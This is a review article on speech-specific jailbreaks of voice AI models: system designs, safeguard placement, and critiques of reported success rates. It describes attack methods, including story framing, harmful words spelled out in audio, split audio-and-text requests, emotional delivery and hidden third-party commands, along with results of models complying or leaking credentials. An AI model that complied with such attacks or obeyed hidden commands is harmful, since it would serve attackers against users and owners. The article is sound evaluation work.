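# Speech-specific jailbreaks of voice-enabled AI models: how success rates are measured and compared

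## How voice models hear a request and where safeguards act

A voice model is a language model that takes speech as input, whether or not it also answers in speech. ChatGPT's voice mode runs on one, as do many commercial voice agents. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and often add further protections around the model. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that its safeguards should block. A speech-specific jailbreak relies on how the attacker words the request for speech, how it sounds, or when it arrives. Researchers report the strength of an attack as a success rate, which is the share of harmful requests (or of attempts) that drew a response that a person, a classifier or another language model judged harmful.

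Jailbreak success rates for voice models are hard to compare, partly because the models process audio differently. One system may reduce a recording to its words, while another also keeps the tone, accent and background noise. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of system was tested and what safeguards it had.

### Jailbreaks and hidden commands

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, formalize the definition. They start from a set of harmful requests and a safety policy. The attack is a function that turns each request into a new input, and an evaluator then judges whether the model's response is unsafe under the policy. Under this definition, the natural baseline for an attack is the same request without the transformation. Some models comply with plain harmful requests, and that compliance shouldn't be credited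 to the attack.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person talking to the model. A hidden command instead comes from a third party, who plays it to somebody else's assistant, perhaps from a loudspeaker or underneath other speech. The victim is the assistant's owner. The command may be innocent in itself, such as a request to unlock a door. An assistant that obeys it has followed an instruction from the wrong person, and a test of whether it refuses harmful requests would miss that failure.

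Some tests combine a hidden command with a request the model should refuse anyway. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide an unsafe instruction behind a harmless foreground request and expect the model to ignore it. Depending on the model, between 46.8% and 81.6% of the unsafe responses involved instructions that the same model handled safely when it received them alone. That share does not measure how often a model fails. Kimi-Audio, an open model, responded unsafely to only 5.1% of the English items, and all of those failures involved instructions it handled safely alone.

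### One request, three systems

Take a caller who asks for something the model should refuse, in a shaky voice, with a television on in the room.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the request, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way, according to OpenAI's announcement of a newer generation of voice models, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The transcript contains the caller's words but not the shaky voice or the television, except where these cause errors in it. Such errors can remove important context. In an example from Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada.

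*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, June 2026), a study of vocal delivery, excludes cascaded systems because transcription discards the tone before these systems make any decision.

A native-audio model processes the sound itself and needs no transcript. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which an audio encoder turns the recording into numerical vectors, a projector maps them into the space where the model represents text, and the language model processes them alongside any typed text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an early description of such a model, since superseded, in which a single neural network handled all inputs and outputs. How much of the shaky voice reaches the language model depends on the encoding. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that designs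 which compress sound into discrete tokens risk losing acoustic cues relevant to safety, while continuous representations keep those cues but give an attacker more to manipulate.

A model may not use all the audio information that reaches it. Billa compared native-audio models with cascades built around the same language model, so any difference had to come from how they handled sound. When sorting news stories by topic, the open model Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the literal transcript in the hidden states of the models he examined, and his interventions indicated that they needed this internal text to do the task. Qwen2-Audio, which is built differently, agreed much less with its cascade, with a low of 0.54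 on judging sentiment. None of these tasks involved refusing a request, so the results are only a reason to suspect that a particular native-audio model may rely on text when deciding whether to refuse.

Bartelds and colleagues tested four production systems that take speech in and give speech out, namely OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played an agent on a call in which the caller's words pointed to one action and the caller's tone of voice to the opposite one. As emergency dispatchers, all four systems ended the call with a crying caller who insisted that everything was fine, in all five runs. As bank officers, they approved 19 of 20 transfers authorised by a caller who sounded frightened. As recruiters, they every time signed up a caller who volunteered sarcastically.

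Yet three of the four models could usually detect the crying, fear or sarcasm when the researchers asked about it directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus labelled the emotional clip correctly in all 20 runs of each test and never applied that label to the neutral clip. An instruction not to rely on the words alone helped in the bank scenario, where Gemini Live then escalated all five frightened calls. The same instruction kept the dispatcher on the line in only one of 20 runs.

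The study's numbers are small, all its voices are synthetic, and none of its requests are harmful. Still, its results suggest that a model can register the tone of a request without the tone influencing its decision. Evidence that a model recognises anger is therefore not evidence that an angry voice will weaken its refusals, which has to be measured directly.

Those systems took turns with the caller, whereas a full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI says GPT‑Live decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. Such a model doesn't have to wait for a finished request. Like any native-audio model, it can preserve words and tone, and it also preserves when each sound arrives relative to its own speech. It must also work out which sounds are meant for it. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025), a test of how these models handle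 overlapping speech, distinguishes a real interruption from a brief "uh-huh", the user talking to someone else, and distant background talk. An attacker can therefore vary the timing of a prompt as well. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) delivered fixed spoken jailbreak prompts as interruptions and found that the effect depended on the delay and the model. One model became less harmful under some conditions.

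GPT‑Live passes harder questions to a separate, more capable model and speaks the result. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether that second model receives sound or text. If it receives text, part of the product behaves as a cascade, and an evaluator who treats the whole product as a native-audio model will misread the results for those harder questions.

### Where a safeguard can act

An input check inspects the request before or while the model answers. In a cascaded system, an ordinary text classifier can easily check the existing transcript. A native-audio model has no such transcript, so the operator can either transcribe the speech separately for the check, which loses the tone as in a cascaded system, or use a classifier that works on the audio. VoiceShield, one of the defences that Feng and colleagues review, is an audio classifier built on the speech recogniser Whisper. With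 a full-duplex model, the check also has to work before the speaker has finished.

Safety training acts inside the model, adjusting its parameters so that it refuses harmful requests by itself. This is often the only protection in an open model that a researcher downloads and runs. Operators can add written instructions to refuse, but these can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. When Lin and colleagues added one such defensive prompt to Qwen2-Audio, refusals of harmful spoken requests rose from 62.0% to 90.0%. The benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model or system refuses, rose from 21.6% to 63.6% on requests with similar wording. Reporting only the refusals of harmful requests would therefore overstate the prompt's benefit.

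An output check examines the model's answer. An operator can withhold a written answer until the check finishes. In live conversation, people expect the voice to start at once, so the check runs while the answer plays. If the check stops the answer partway through, the user may or may not have already heard the harmful content.

The system can also end the session. This does little about harmful content already spoken, but it stops the attacker from trying again in the same conversation, which matters a good deal for attacks that rely on persistence or gradual escalation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a product that combines safety training with all of these measures.

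Input checks, output checks and ending the session are system-level safeguards because they operate outside the model. Evaluating a finished product tests these safeguards together with the model's safety training, while evaluating a model from downloaded parameters usually tests only the training. The two results measure different things, even if the underlying model is the same.

### Why safety training on text may not reach sound

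Developers have done most of their safety work on text. They can hope that refusals carry over to speech for free, since a native-audio model maps sound into the same internal space as writing. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, work out when this should happen. Take a set of prompts in written form and the same prompts read aloud. Each version produces a distribution of internal representations, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the spoken distribution departs from the written one. If that divergence is at most δ, then

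|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

If δ = 0.02, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. When δ is 2 or more, the bound adds no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 100 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak that works in writing will also work when read aloud. But the inequality holds in both directions, so a model whose speech and text representations are closely aligned should also carry its refusals over to speech. The paper treats a cascaded system as the extreme case with δ = 0, which is true only if the transcript is accurate. Where the representations are far apart, the theorem gives no guarantee, and safety training on text may not carry over to spoken requests.

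Lin and colleagues found signs of such a gap. They tried to push models towards refusal with activation steering, which takes the average difference between a model's internal states for two groups of inputs, such as harmful and harmless ones, and adds that difference while the model answers. The technique works on text models. When they computed the difference from speech in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, jailbreak success rates did not fall and even rose. Their plots of Qwen2-Audio's internal states suggest a reason. Harmful and harmless texts start out mixed together and separate in the middle layers, whereas harmful and harmless recordings are separate in every layer. Because the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, they are better evidence that speech and text differ inside this model than of how they differ.

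Behavioural tests suggest that some safeguards carry over from text to speech better than others, so a single figure for "transfer to speech" would hide the differences. Wang and colleagues found that plain refusals carried over well. Gemini‑3‑Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% when it received them as clean audio. Protection of credentials such as account numbers and API keys did not carry over. The same model leaked them in 23.9% of cases from text and 77.7% from clean speech.

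*RedVox* (2026), a comparison of speech models across languages, tested written harmful requests with a recording of silence or noise attached. Open models gave more unsafe answers to these than to the text alone, with an increase of up to 20% for Voxtral. The recordings contained no speech, so poor speech recognition cannot explain the increase. Audio input itself seems to weaken these models' refusals.

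### Four layers of attack

Feng and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker intervenes between the words and the model's reasoning. The last column of the table follows from how a cascaded system works and is not part of their scheme.

| Layer | What the attacker changes | What reaches the language model of a cascaded system |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (wording) | The words, for example by setting the request in a story or placing it among harmless material | All of it, if the transcript is accurate |
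| Acoustic (speaking style) | Accent, emotion, apparent age or gender, manner of speaking | Only the transcription errors it causes |
| Signal | The recording, through ordinary audio processing or a disturbance computed against a particular model | Only the transcription errors it causes |
| Embedding (internal representation) | The speech tokens or encoder outputs inside a native-audio model | Nothing comparable, since the language model receives text |

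The scheme helps identify what an experiment varied, and Feng and colleagues use three of its layers in their own comparison of attacks on ten open models. The borders between layers are less firm than they look in the table. Feng and colleagues count a change of spoken language as acoustic, although translation changes the words. The speed of speech appears in two places, as speaking rate when a synthetic voice talks faster and as tempo when software speeds up the finished recording. Timing has no layer of its own, so the interruption attacks on full-duplex models don't fit well in any layer.

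### Two senses of "speech-specific"

Authors use "speech-specific" in two senses. In the weaker sense, the attack only has to be delivered through an audio channel. In the stronger sense, it succeeds because of the sound itself, and the same words in a neutral voice would have failed.

A jailbreak written for text and read aloud by text-to-speech software can be speech-specific only in the weaker sense. Chen and colleagues found that such attacks performed about as well as dedicated audio attacks, and often better, which gives reason to doubt that sound explains the success of audio attacks. Even an attack called Speech-Specific Jailbreak relies largely on wording, because it works by spelling out harmful words letter by letter.

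The two senses require different comparisons. Researchers can measure what the audio channel adds by giving the model the same request as text and as speech. Measuring what the sound adds requires a same-words control, a recording of the attack's words in a neutral delivery. *VoxSafeBench* includes both kinds of comparison. Its first tier presents each item as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and backgrounds. Its second tier keeps a harmless transcript fixed and changes one audible property, such as whether an adult or a child asks how to use a power drill. On items with a child's voice, the best system took the voice into account in 49.3% of its answers. The safest of three text models responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases when given the same words and a note that the speaker was a child.

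These second-tier items are not strictly jailbreaks, because the words contain nothing to refuse, but the same design can also be used with harmful requests. If an angry recording succeeds on 40% of requests and a neutral recording of the same words succeeds on 35%, anger accounts for at most five percentage points. Reporting only the 40% does not show that sound had any effect.

### What the attacker can reach

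An attacker with white-box access can inspect a model's parameters and internal states and calculate which small change to a recording would make the model more likely to comply. AdvWave, an attack that optimises disturbances in the audio, works this way. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial service, can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still vary the wording and speaking style of a request using a microphone or a synthetic voice. Attacks on internal representations generally require at least partial access to the model's internals, so researchers develop them on open models.

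Chen and colleagues let the attacker send both text and audio in their main experiments, but only audio in a stricter version. The audio-only version matters for voice products such as telephone lines, where an attack that also needs typed text would not work.

Black-box access also covers very different situations. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models with only black-box access, and they warn that commercial services and full-duplex systems may differ substantially in their interfaces, safeguards and streaming behaviour. A customer probing a commercial service sees only the final result, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that stopped the request before the model answered.

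## Jailbreaks that depend on what is said

An attacker can read a written jailbreak aloud, set the harmful request inside a story, or split the request so that its harmful part reaches the model only as audio. All three attacks rely on the words, so their success rates should be compared with those for the same words given as text. Several well-known success rates come from experiments that did not include this comparison.

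### Plain harmful requests, typed and spoken

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "speech-specific jailbreak" in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*. Before building an attack, they measured how five voice models answered plain harmful questions. Four were open models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN), and the fifth was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now superseded. The researchers asked each model 350 questions from seven categories, five times each, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results.

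The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model received only the typed question. In the second, it received a synthetic recording of the question and a typed instruction to give detailed steps. In the third, it received the typed question with nearly the same instruction, which shows the instruction's effect without audio. The table gives the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts.

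| Model | Typed question alone | Typed question with instruction | Spoken question with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.71% | 44.00% | 77.24% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 20.95% | 28.48% | 56.67% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.76% | 63.90% | 67.33% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.43% | 70.29% | 75.33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00% | 0.38% | 1.81% |

The study's abstract reports an average success rate of 69.14% on spoken questions for the open models, calculated from the four open models' rates in the last column. The average is 51.4% when success is counted per attempt.

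Every model has a higher success rate when the question is spoken with the instruction than when it is typed alone. For SALMONN-7B, the instruction accounts for most of the increase, 31 of 35 percentage points. Speech adds a further 33 points beyond the instruction's effect for Qwen-Audio and 28 for Qwen2-Audio.

Qwen2-Audio can also take a recording with no typed text, and an appendix reports results for that mode. The recording alone drew a harmful answer to 25.43% of the questions, less than five percentage points above the rate for the typed question alone. The instruction by itself added about eight points, while speech and instruction together added 36, bringing the rate to 56.67%. Most of that increase therefore came from combining the two. For evaluating a telephone agent, where callers can't type, 25.43% is the more relevant figure.

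The researchers also tested the four open models by typing the harmful question and attaching 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. Compared with no audio, this changed the share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered harmfully by up to 32.58 percentage points. Random noise affected all four models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models. *RedVox* later found a similar weakness in other open models.

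Speaking a request instead of typing it both moves the words into audio and gives the model audio to process. For comparing typed and spoken requests, a typed request with a silent recording attached would therefore be a closer control than a typed request alone.

### Text jailbreaks read aloud

In the first tests, jailbreaks read aloud worked less often than asking the harmful question directly. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone running the ChatGPT app in May 2024. They used 30 harmful questions from six categories, and two of the researchers judged the answers. Seven of the 30 plain questions (23.3%) drew an answer with each of three voices. The researchers then played five jailbreaks that had worked well in writing on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and these succeeded in 3.3% of attempts.

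Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The recordings averaged 171 seconds, and the app sometimes began answering at a pause, before the recording reached the harmful question. The app gave a short refusal to most of the other attempts, even when the researchers replaced the harmful question with simple arithmetic, so it may have been recognising the jailbreaks themselves. Either problem could block a prompt that would otherwise have worked. It is also unclear whether the app was passing audio directly to GPT-4o at that date. If it was still transcribing speech first, the study measured a cascaded system.

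Chen and colleagues provide a better comparison because they gave five native-audio models the same jailbreaks both as text and read aloud. They used three automated methods to write a prompt for each of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench query set. PAP uses persuasion techniques from social science, AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies that have worked, and ReNeLLM nests the request inside another task, such as completing code. An automated scorer, StrongReject, rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. The averages below are therefore mean scores, not the share of requests that succeeded.

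| Input | Typed | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Of the 15 pairings of a model with a jailbreak method, 14 scored lower in speech than in text. The exception was PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which scored 0.79 typed and 0.82 spoken. On a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model, PAP scored 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken. These results don't suggest that speech strengthens a written jailbreak, although with a persuasive prompt and a capable model, speech may lower the score only slightly.

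The models refused the spoken versions only slightly more often. About 94% of their answers to spoken jailbreaks contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 97% to 99% for typed ones. Most of the lost score must therefore come from answers that were vaguer or less relevant. ReNeLLM's prompts are poorly suited to speech because they depend on symbols and line breaks that text-to-speech software drops or reads out as ordinary words.

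Some of the loss depends on the model. InteractiveOmni's score fell by more than half with every method. To explain such differences, Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence δ between a model's representations of typed and spoken prompts, and used √(δ/2) as an upper bound on the drop in score. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated δ for PAP was 0.02, which gives a bound of 0.10, and the observed drop was 0.09. For AutoDAN-Turbo, δ was 0.22, the bound was 0.33 and the observed drop was 0.25. For ReNeLLM, δ was 3.33, which puts the bound above 1, the largest possible drop, so it set no limit. The observed drop was 0.26. On InteractiveOmni, δ exceeded 3 for all three methods, so the bound set no limit there either.

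The figures fit the theory but only weakly confirm it. The researchers reduced each representation to 15 dimensions before estimating δ, which can hide a difference between speech and text but can't create one. The true divergences may therefore be larger and the true limits looser.

The comparison also favours text prompts, because the jailbreak methods searched for wording that worked on a model's text input, and the researchers then read that wording aloud. A search that used the model's answers to speech might have found better spoken prompts.

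For products that accept only speech, Chen and colleagues developed the PAP prompts on Qwen3-Omni, kept those that scored at least 0.75 there, and read them to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, compared with 0.27 for Shen and colleagues' 2024 voice attack and 0.21 for editing the sound of plain requests. The comparison favors PAP, because the other two attacks were tested on all 100 requests, while PAP was tested only on the 70 or more that had already worked on Qwen3-Omni. Still, PAP would average about 0.5 even if every discarded request had scored zero.

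Chen and colleagues subtitled their May 2026 revision of the paper *Modality Alignment Supercharges Audio Attacks via Text Transfer*. The February results support a more modest claim, that close alignment lets a spoken jailbreak approach the strength of the written one.

### Stories and role-play

The 2024 voice attack was a short piece of fiction. After seeing long jailbreaks fail, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a setting and a character to play, then presented the harmful request as the plot. The scripts averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to speak. Three versions succeeded on an average of 77.8% of the questions.

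The study's abstract compares that result with the 3.3% for text jailbreaks read aloud. The 23.3% for questions spoken without any jailbreak is the better baseline, since it shows how often an attacker would succeed anyway. The researchers also tested one version with parts removed. It succeeded on 73.3% of questions when complete, 46.7% without the character, and 30.0% when only the reworded request remained. These figures are rough because they come from 30 questions, but they suggest that the story mattered.

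The result doesn't show whether speech made a difference, because the researchers never tested the same stories as typed text. It is also specific to when the test was run. When Chen and colleagues tried the three stories on the June 2025 GPT-4o audio model, the average score was 0.06. They used a different scale and interface, so comparing their score with the earlier result doesn't show how much the safeguards improved.

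Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, asked whether an expressive voice makes a story more effective as a jailbreak. Their abstract describes a harmful request embedded in a narrative and reports a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, well above text-only baselines. That rate and the baselines come from different experiments, although the abstract reads as if they compare the same story spoken and written.

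The story experiment used DeepInception, an existing written jailbreak that nests stories inside one another. The researchers tested it as typed text and as synthetic speech, in a neutral voice and in five other styles, such as authoritative or warm. GPT-4o acted as the judge. The table shows their results on 300 requests from JailbreakBench. For two of the three models, it also shows results for the plain requests without a story.

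| Model | Plain request, neutral voice | Story, typed | Story, neutral voice | Story, best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3% | 84.00% | 88.00% | 88.33% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 40.00% | 47.33% | 66.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | not reported | 76.67% | 62.33% | 70.33% |

On Gemini, nearly all of the increase in success comes from the story, which raises the rate from 4.3% to 88.00% with no change of voice. Adding the best of the five voice styles makes only one more request out of 300 succeed. Typing the story works almost as well as speaking it.

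Delivery matters more on GPT-4o Realtime. The most successful style beat the neutral voice by 19 points. The researchers picked that style after seeing the results, but the other four also beat the neutral voice, by 9 to 13 points. On Qwen2.5-Omni, speech lowered the success rate, but not because the model became more cautious. Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both.

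The 98.26% success rate comes from a different attack on another query set, AdvBench. On AdvBench, the story succeeded against Gemini 86.15% of the time when typed, 84.03% in a neutral voice and 88.65% in the best style. The researchers reached 98.26% with the black-box version of AdvWave, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request and software reads each version aloud. They ran 30 rounds and carried the best-scoring style forward each time. The same procedure with a standard voice reached 89.61%.

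That 89.61% is the only baseline for the 98.26% success rate, since the researchers did not run a typed version of this attack. The 8.65-point gap may reflect differences in wording as well as delivery, because the wording evolves from round to round and the expressive and neutral recordings need not end up with the same words. Repeated rewriting combined with expressive voices almost always succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced, but this result does not isolate the effect of a story.

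Yu and colleagues report the story results inconsistently. For the neutral voice on AdvBench, their main results list 84.03% for Gemini and 56.15% for Qwen2.5-Omni, but a separate comparison of typed, neutral and expressive versions lists 88.0% and 80.3%. The same comparison labels its expressive results "authoritative", but the numbers match the best of the five styles. For GPT-4o Realtime, it lists 57.9%, whereas the authoritative voice reached 53.65%.

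Two smaller checks avoid some of these problems. One used human speakers for 20 requests, and the other used different text-to-speech software for 50. In both, neutral speech succeeded no more often than typed requests on either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Requests split between audio and text

The strongest evidence that speech adds something to a jailbreak comes from attacks that conceal part of the request in the audio. Yang, Qu and colleagues designed one because Gemini 1.5 Pro had refused almost all of their plain questions, whether typed or spoken. They simplified 50 AdvBench requests until each contained one harmful word. A voice spelled out that word letter by letter, while a typed prompt contained the rest of the question and an instruction to put the parts together.

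| Input to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harmful answers, share of all attempts | Questions with a harmful answer in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain typed question | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Jailbreak prompt, word spelled in typed letters | 10.53% | 27.33% |
| Jailbreak prompt, word spoken normally | 35.87% | 62.67% |
| Jailbreak prompt, word spelled aloud | 43.20% | 70.67% |

The study reports a headline success rate of 70.67%, counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. The per-attempt rate is 43.20%. Comparing the 70.67% with a per-attempt rate from another study will make this attack look more effective than it is.

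Comparing typed letters with spoken letters tests the same content in writing and in audio, which earlier experiments did not do. Moving one word from text to audio quadrupled the success rate per attempt. Spelling the word out contributed much less, since simply saying it already gave a rate of 35.87%. When a question counts as a success if any of five attempts works, spelling adds eight percentage points, or four of the 50 questions.

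Yang, Qu and colleagues think that Gemini's safeguards screened the query for openly harmful content, and that splitting the request made both halves look harmless. If they are right, the audio serves to hide part of the request, and how the voice sounds doesn't matter. Transcribing the recording and checking it together with the typed prompt would then expose the whole request.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers could not see what the safeguards examined. The typed-letter condition also had no audio attached, and the researchers' tests on open models showed that even meaningless audio can change how a model responds, so the presence of audio may itself explain the difference. Testing typed letters with a silent recording would have separated the two explanations.

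Results from later attempts to repeat the attack vary widely. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 13.41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.94% on Qwen3-Omni. Chen and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.70 on Qwen3-Omni. A mean score is not the same as a success rate, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The studies also used different material: Yang, Zhang and colleagues took 246 ready-made items from an existing benchmark, while Chen and colleagues made new recordings and had GPT-5 choose which word to hide. Neither study shows which difference mattered, so a success rate for "the spelling attack" means little unless the items and the typed prompt are reported with it.

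Yang, Zhang and colleagues split requests in another way in SACRED-Bench, their set of audio attacks. A language model turns a harmful instruction into a conversation between two people, and software voices both parts. The target model receives the recording and a typed question about it that looks harmless by itself. Across 717 such items, the success rate was 63.93% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.67% on GPT-4o and 96.48% on Qwen2-Audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own.

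The benchmark's headline figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.75%, covers two kinds of item besides conversations. One overlaps harmful speech with harmless speech, and the other plays harmful sounds under harmless speech. For both, the researchers ask the model whether the recording is suitable for some purpose, such as playing it to a child, and count a wrong "yes" as a successful attack. A model that answers wrongly has failed to recognise harmful audio, but it hasn't provided anything harmful, so the 63.93% for conversations is the figure to compare with other jailbreaks. The overall figure also doesn't match the stated sizes of the three parts, which give a weighted average of about 73%.

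To find out why the conversations worked, the researchers ran two comparisons on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conversation with its typed question succeeded 78.58% of the time, compared with 57.96% when the harmful instruction was typed and 65.03% when harmful speech was the only input. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the combination of harmless text and harmful audio. But the conversation also uses different words from the direct instruction, so the increase could come from the conversational form alone. They did not test this by typing a transcript of the conversation followed by the same question.

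The 57.96% is puzzling because Yang, Qu and colleagues recorded 0% for plain typed questions on a model with the same name. The two teams used different requests and judges, and perhaps different safety settings. Whatever the cause, such a high typed baseline suggests that much of the 78.58% comes from requests the model would have answered anyway, at least as this judge scored them.

The results for SALMONN-Guard, which the same team trained to examine audio and text together, fit the hiding-place explanation. The guard let through 14.08% of the conversation items and none of the spelling items, although its training data contained no spelling attacks. The team checked for false alarms only on harmless versions of its overlapping-audio items, so the tests don't show how often the guard would block a harmless question about a recorded conversation.

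The spelling and conversation attacks both require the attacker to type as well as speak. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who can type could use a written jailbreak instead. In their tests on five models, these two attacks each averaged 0.62, while the three written jailbreaks averaged between 0.71 and 0.87.

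## Jailbreaks that depend on how and when it is said

An attacker can also keep the same words and change the voice, the recording or the moment of delivery. Only a control with an identical transcript can show whether such a change matters.

Fixing the transcript is necessary but not quite enough, because an angry recording may also be louder than the neutral one or come from a different speaker. Both recordings should get the same number of attempts, the same typed instruction (if any) and the same judge. A model may also mishear the words in a distorted recording. Researchers usually screen for this with a speech recogniser and discard recordings with too many errors. Playing both recordings to a cascaded system would be a stronger check, because any difference in its results must come from the transcription.

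### Delivery and emotion

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, report that delivery has a very large effect when the words are held fixed. They took 100 harmful requests from two query sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used commercial text-to-speech software to render each in six ways. Five of the six recordings used the same synthetic voice. The commanding one required a different, lower voice, so it differs from the neutral recording in speaker as well as delivery. They equalised the loudness and dropped five requests, three of them because a speech recogniser's transcript differed too much from the text. The models received only audio, in a single turn. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it and it had some substance beyond any refusal.

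The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per request.

| Delivery | Harmful answers, out of 95 | Success rate | Words per minute | Pitch variance relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 40.0% | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 36.8% | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding (different voice) | 29 | 30.5% | 140 | 0.9 |
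| Whisper | 28 | 29.5% | 120 | 0.4 |

The five altered deliveries have little in common acoustically. Panic is faster than neutral speech and varies more in pitch, while whispering is slower and flatter, yet both raise the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The model's refusals therefore seem more likely to weaken whenever speech isn't neutral than only in response to one particular emotion. Qian and Li similarly suggest that safety training may have included little emotionally intense speech. Each delivery changes several properties at once, so their design can't separate the effects of pitch and speed.

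The study's headline success rate is 46.3% (44 of 95 requests), counting a request as a success if any of its six recordings worked. The extra attempts add little to this rate, since the five same-voice recordings together succeeded on 40 requests, only two more than the panic recording alone.

Another test compared emotional wording with emotional delivery. Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded on 11 requests, neutral wording with emotional delivery on 44, and the two together on 48. The 44 equals the total for all six recordings and is higher than the count for any single delivery, so it apparently pools several attempts. If the flat recordings had one attempt each, the comparison exaggerates the gap, although panicked delivery alone would still succeed on far more requests than emotional wording in a flat voice.

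**Proposed mechanism.** To look for an explanation, Qian and Li examined Qwen2-Audio's internal states on a separate set of 200 examples and identified a direction associated with refusing. Neutral recordings scored +0.42 along it, fast ones −0.18, commanding ones −0.24 and panicked ones −0.31. The researchers then tried activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another. They patched a single attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the input. Replacing its state with the one from a benign input made harmful answers less frequent, while a random replacement changed little. Qian and Li give no rates for these tests and treat them as a source of hypotheses.

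They also suggest that the model may interpret a distressed voice as a sign of an emergency and try to help. Requests about self-harm had the highest success rate (10 of 15), which fits this explanation. But requests about illegal activities were close behind (10 of 17), and it is less obvious why a sense of emergency would make the model more likely to comply with those.

**Human recordings.** Three people each recorded the same 20 requests. Coached panic succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (41.7%) and a commanding delivery in 19 of 60 (31.7%), close to the results for synthetic speech on Qwen2-Audio. This is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to one text-to-speech product. However, the study reports no neutral human recordings, so it can't separate the effect of delivery from the effect of the words in human speech. The 60 recordings also share 20 requests and three speakers, which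 makes them much less informative than 60 independent trials. Recordings played from a smartphone a metre away still drew harmful answers, but at lower rates, which the paper doesn't give.

Qian and Li ran the same attack on three more models, including GPT-4o's audio preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. The attack had six attempts per request, while the typed-text and neutral-speech controls had one. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

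| Model | Any of six deliveries | Controls, one attempt | Upper limit for six control attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 95 (15.8%) | 1.5–2.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% | 2.3–3.4% | 19% |
| SALMONN | 39.8% | 5.1–7.2% | 36% |

If one attempt succeeds with average probability *p*, six attempts succeed at least once on at most 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ of requests. The column uses each model's higher control rate as *p*. Six neutral attempts would probably succeed on far fewer requests than this limit, since a request that fails once tends to fail again. They could still account for a good part of each gap, and only a control with six attempts would show how much. The Qwen2-Audio result doesn't have this problem, because it holds when each side gets one attempt.

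The control percentages are also odd. Out of 95 requests, one success is 1.1% and two are 2.1%, so 1.5% is impossible. Of the other control rates, only 2.1% fits 95 requests, and the 21.2% and 39.8% don't fit either. Qian and Li say they took these percentages from their evaluation logs and left out the counts for compactness. The figures could be averages over repeated runs or come from a different number of requests. Qian and Li call the cross-model figures descriptive and don't treat them as a second audited benchmark.

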